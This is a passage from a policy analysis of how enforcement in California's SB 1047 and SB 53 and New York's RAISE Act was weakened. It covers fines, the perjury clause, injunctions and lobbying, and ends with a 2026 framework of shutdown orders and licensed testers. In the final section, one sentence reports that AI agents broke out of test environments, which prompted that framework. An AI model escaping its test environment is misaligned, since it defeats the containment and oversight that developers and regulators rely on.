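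There is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the limit on fines. *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a San Francisco Chronicle story reprinted by Government Technology, reported that Wiener had agreed to several amendments Anthropic suggested, including the narrower power to sue. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, quoted Wiener as accepting "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believing he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. But Wiener had already promised to restructure enforcement in June, before Anthropic wrote. These accounts also leave out what Wicks wanted, so it is unclear whether the committee would have released the bill without the changes. The Los Angeles Times reported only that some people thought the amendments made passage in the Assembly more likely.

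Wiener removed the perjury clause for a different reason, presumably because he had failed to correct what he saw as false descriptions of it. Government Technology described the clause as ammunition for Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, and others who claimed that the bill would put developers in jail. Its own summary repeated part of the mistake by saying that developers could have faced perjury charges if they certified a model as reasonably safe and the model then ran amok. An officer who believed the certificate was true would not have committed perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the meaning of perjury among the points that opponents had misrepresented, and Wiener made the same complaint when he announced the clause's removal.

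### Who still opposed the amended bill

Anthropic came closest to supporting the amended bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was much better and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to TechYes. He stopped short of endorsing it and complained about injunctions in the same letter.

OpenAI opposed the amended bill. In the week after the committee hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions. If he was right, no change to the fines or the timing of suits could have satisfied OpenAI.

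Meta, which released its Llama models for anyone to download, objected mainly to the bill's effect on open models. Developers that release models this way worry about being held responsible for what strangers do with them. The looser standard adopted in August helped a little, but developers still had duties over versions that other people had modified.

The trade associations acknowledged the concessions but still opposed the bill. In their *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote that the amendments touched on perjury and the timing of training but left most of their core concerns unaddressed. They still objected to liability for other people's misuse, customer checks by data centres, the required shutdown capability and vague terms. They overstated the bill when they compared developers to engine makers who had to "guarantee" that nobody would misuse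 an engine, since the final text required reasonable care. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which several opponents signed, credited the bill's supporters with good faith but argued that the bill's basic fault was regulating the development of models instead of their misuse, and that no amendment could fix this.

### The letters from Congress

On 15 August, the day the committee acted, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives urged Newsom to veto the bill. The signers included Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They feared "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", as quoted in Government Technology. They argued that AI safety science was in its infancy and that the bill focused on the most extreme harms while neglecting deepfakes and disinformation.

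The signers were judging the text before it was amended. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had already raised the objection that came closest to addressing enforcement in a letter to Wiener dated 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the bill based liability on technical guidance that did not yet exist. Anthropic had made a similar argument about early penalties. But Lofgren did not propose delaying suits until harm occurred, and she did not mention perjury or the size of the fines.

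On 19 August, after reading the amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo thanked Wiener for the improvements but still asked the Assembly to reject the bill. They argued that the evidence behind it was weak, that it would harm open-source development and that the rules should be federal. They pointed out that a developer in another state could release an open model that Californians would then download, and they preferred federal controls on the physical materials needed for biological and chemical weapons. None of these arguments depends on when an attorney general can sue or how much a court can fine.

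In their letter, Lofgren and Eshoo supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections and CalCompute, its plan for a public computing cluster, and called its new public reporting requirements a positive change. SB 53 began with the first two, and Wiener added public reporting later. There is no evidence that he worked from the letter, but he would have known which parts of SB 1047 its critics in his own party could accept.

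### What Newsom's veto message objects to

In his three-page *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objects mainly to the bill's scope and its evidence. He doesn't mention the attorney general, civil penalties, injunctions, liability or perjury.

Newsom questions whether a law should select models by the cost and amount of computing used to train them. He argues that a smaller, specialised model might prove as dangerous as a large one or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objects that SB 1047 applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.

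He writes that California should not settle for a law that isn't informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how fast they are changing. He accepts that California may have to act alone if Congress does not, but wants its rules to be based on science.

When Newsom touches on enforcement in his veto message, he supports it. He agrees with Wiener that the state cannot wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and writes that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". A reader of this message alone might have expected the next bill to cover more models and keep or raise the fines.

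SB 53, the next bill, kept SB 1047's computing threshold and reserved its fines for companies with large revenues. It leaves small specialised models free of duties, as SB 1047 would have, yet Newsom signed it. His objection to SB 1047's scope therefore cannot have been decisive by itself. Perhaps scope mattered less once the duties were lighter, since a badly aimed duty to publish documents does less harm than a badly aimed ban on releasing a model. Newsom may also have thought that the expert working group he set up alongside the veto had given him the evidence he wanted.

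The veto message may also have left out some of Newsom's reasons. At a technology conference in San Francisco on 17 September 2024, twelve days before the veto, he expressed concern about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers. Developers would hold back their models mainly because they feared being sued, so he may well have had liability in mind. This is the best evidence that enforcement played some part in the veto, but it is thin because he did not say which provision worried him or what change would have reassured him.

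The veto message's arguments resemble those of particular opponents. In its August alert, the Chamber had complained that the bill equated size with risk and so left cheaper, more efficient models unchecked. After the veto, Lofgren said that any framework should rest on empirical data, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Roll Call (2024) reported that Newsom vetoed the bill at the urging of critics including Google, Mozilla and the eight House Democrats, and Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) named OpenAI, Meta and prominent researchers among the opponents. It is hard to establish which of these opponents, if any, persuaded him, because their arguments were widespread by September.

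The veto may have weakened enforcement more through its later effects than its immediate ones. Mehta Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, complained that the working group's June 2025 report did not substantively discuss liability. They expected legislators to conclude that a new liability bill would also be vetoed, and they compared the working group to the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies. That comparison seems unfair, given that Newsom signed a law based on the report within four months. But they were right about the omission, and the San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) likewise describes the group's recommendations as more concerned with transparency than with penalising companies. The right to damages that SB 1047 would have given the attorney general dropped out of the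 Californian debate without Newsom ever arguing against it in writing.

### Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 by margins large enough to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of the members of each house. Legislators rarely override vetoes, and Hochul negotiated as if an override were not a threat. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she first proposed replacing the entire act with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53 and treated this as her best offer. The sponsors would not accept so weak a bill, and the talks stalled for a while.

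The legislators won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the stricter wording on frameworks and the new state office. They also got the reporting duty to start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, whereas Hochul's proposal required a report only once an incident had definitely occurred.

The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the test that covered developers by computing cost. City & State explains that the cost test mattered to them because a revenue test misses start-ups that raise billions from investors and train powerful models while earning almost nothing, as well as some Chinese developers with low revenue. The article does not mention the fines, although Hochul cut them by 90%. Perhaps the sponsors cared less about the fines than about coverage and the release ban, or the reporter had no room for them.

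Most of the industry's recorded influence on New York's act came indirectly, through California. The San Francisco Standard reported that Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet lobbied against SB 53, and City & State describes the final bill as significantly changed at the behest of powerful AI developers. Hochul took that text as her starting point, including its $1 million penalty cap, so the industry did not have to persuade Albany that $10 million was too much. State Senator Gounardes accused technology and venture capital firms of trying "to literally write their own AI safety laws for us". His description is partisan, since he was a party to the negotiation, but it fits the order of events.

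In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would spend against Assemblymember Bores in his campaign for Congress, and it cited the RAISE Act. This put pressure on a sponsor of the bill, but it is not evidence of what anyone asked of Hochul.

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump issued an executive order that called for national AI standards and told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). Negotiators had some warning, because a letter of 26 November from Matsui (2025), a California congresswoman, described a draft that would withhold broadband grants and other federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The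 order gave Hochul a new reason to match California, because a second state with nearly the same law adds little to the patchwork of rules that the White House complained about. However, she presented her signature as a response to federal inaction, and no document connects the order to the lower fines.

### Which arguments caused which changes

The table sets out what happened to each provision and how far the documents show that the stated argument was responsible.

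| Provision | What happened to it | At which point | Who asked for the change | Stated argument | Did the argument cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-harm penalties | SB 1047 kept them only for imminent risk; SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act allow them for four listed breaches | Appropriations Committee, August 2024; in New York, Hochul's negotiations | Anthropic in California; Hochul in New York | Nobody knew best practice yet, and officials lacked expertise; in New York, the duties were too vague | Probably in California, where Wiener accepted Anthropic's amendments, though he had promised changes earlier. Unclear in New York |
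| Penalties set by training cost | Survived every amendment to SB 1047 and fell with the bill | Newsom's veto, September 2024 | Nobody on record | None against the formula; Newsom objected to cost and computing as tests of coverage | No. The argument concerned another part of the bill |
| High fixed fines | SB 53's top fine fell from $10 million to $1 million; RAISE's fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million | Assembly floor amendments, September 2025; Hochul's negotiations, December 2025 | Unnamed opponents in California; Hochul in New York | General "opposition concerns" in California; matching California in New York | Partly. Committee staff linked the Californian cut to opposition, without saying whose. Hochul's argument was for uniformity in general |
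| Perjury certification | Removed; a signed statement without an oath replaced it, and SB 53 and RAISE have neither | Appropriations Committee, August 2024 | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and trade associations | Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Yes, as far as documents can show it. Wiener cited the misrepresentation when he dropped the clause |

The best-documented removal followed the worst argument, a claim about perjury that misdescribed the crime. That claim led to the complete removal of the perjury provision within about two months. Anthropic argued more carefully against penalties before harm occurs, but won only a limit on them.

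This record does not show that bad arguments work better. Wiener gave up little by removing the perjury clause, since lying to a state office probably remained a crime under general law, and he took away his opponents' most quotable line. He might have dropped the clause even if the objection had been much weaker. Documents of this kind are also more likely to record public campaigns than private conversations. If a company's lobbyist asked the governor's staff for a $1 million cap over the phone in August 2025, the record would look the same.

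### Does giving up enforcement win a signature?

The sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 both weakened their bills' enforcement. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 five weeks after its last amendments but signed SB 53. Hochul signed RAISE after cutting its fines. The evidence is poor for the explanation that the concessions on SB 1047 were too small and that a governor will sign once the fines are low enough.

Neither legislature seems to have needed the concessions to pass its bill. California's Senate passed SB 1047 almost unanimously when it still had the perjury clause and fines for any breach, and New York's legislature passed RAISE by large margins with its original, higher fines. The August amendments may have saved SB 1047 in the Appropriations Committee, but nobody can know what the committee would have done without them.

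The concessions did not win over the opponents. OpenAI, Meta and the trade associations still opposed SB 1047 after it lost its perjury clause and most of its early penalties. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and TechNet then lobbied against SB 53, which had smaller fines and no ban on releases, and Newsom signed it over their objections. The opposition was similar in both years but the outcomes differed, so the opponents' consent cannot have been the deciding factor. Anthropic moved from lukewarm approval in 2024 to open support in 2025, which may have made it easier for Newsom to sign. But the smaller fines were not the only part of SB 53 that suited Anthropic, since its duties did too.

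A more promising explanation is that Wiener negotiated with the wrong people in 2024. Newsom generally took no position on pending bills, as Government Technology noted that August, so the sponsors made concessions to companies and legislators without knowing what the governor wanted. In 2025 Wiener worked on the final amendments with the governor's administration before the last votes, and in New York the legislature dealt directly with the governor. Both of those bills became law.

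SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's release ban and its requirements for audits and a shutdown capability, and Hochul removed the release ban from RAISE. A lower fine will not persuade a governor who opposes a release ban to sign one. The politics had also changed by September 2025. The White House was calling for a moratorium on state AI laws, and Newsom could present SB 53 as filling a gap left by the federal government.

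Three bills are too few to separate all these influences, and RAISE is hardly an independent case because Hochul copied most of the text that Newsom had already signed. The record supports the modest claim that giving up the perjury clause and most early penalties was not enough to save SB 1047. It is unknown whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 with its $10 million fine for knowing, dangerous and repeated violations, but it seems quite possible because the fine would have applied to almost no one.

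### What the November 2026 framework would bring back

Newsom has since returned to several ideas from the bill he vetoed. On 18 September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety law by 16 November. He asked for a "kill switch" and outside safety evaluators, both of which SB 1047 would have required, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

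The Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and a panel of four outside experts. Newsom released it on 18 November, two days after Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and be able to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors, and that independent organisations test models throughout training and deployment.

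UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that a proposal would let officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed.

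The framework's shutdown power revives pre-harm enforcement and in one way goes beyond anything in SB 1047. It lets officials stop a model first and leaves the developer to go to court afterwards, whereas every version of SB 1047 required the attorney general to persuade a court before a model came off the market. But officials need compelling evidence of an imminent threat, so they could not use the power against an ordinary breach, such as a developer skipping its promised biological weapons tests and releasing a model that seems harmless.

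The independent testers would catch that developer because they would have access to the model and would give the state unredacted findings. California would license these testers and might assign them to developers itself, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). SB 1047 would have let each developer hire its own auditor. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

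It is less clear what would happen to a developer that failed the tests. Jefferson Public Radio's list of the recommendations includes no higher fine, no penalty tied to training cost and no certificate under oath. SB 53's fines cover four breaches, and failing to meet the state's new standards is not one of them. If legislators adopt the standards, they will have to set the penalty for breaking one, and the arguments of 2024 and 2025 about the timing of lawsuits and the size of penalties will start again. Anthropic's 2024 argument that nobody yet knew best practice would carry less weight once the state had written standards and licensed testers had applied them.

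None of this is binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and a new governor will decide whether to sign them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", according to Jefferson Public Radio. Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar welcomed the report's work on independent evaluation but did not comment on the shutdown power in the remarks quoted there.

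In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, revived high fines in a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it would fine the largest developers up to $1 million a day for noncompliance and require two outside audits a year. A daily fine settles how to count violations, which SB 53 leaves open. It would still not deter the developer in the earlier example, which gains $2.5 million for each day it cuts from its testing. The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the obvious targets, so the states might lose their own suits in exchange for a larger federal fine. Wiener, who won Nancy Pelosi's House seat in November, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation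 there.

Criminal penalties have reappeared only in a proposed ballot initiative. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the measure would allow new civil and criminal penalties, and a commission would review frontier developers' protection plans, issue or revoke annual certifications, and make emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. The initiative would not restore SB 1047's perjury clause, because the commission would issue the certificate, whereas SB 1047 required a company officer to sign it. State law requires the office's analysis before supporters can collect signatures, and the analysis does not indicate how much support the measure has.
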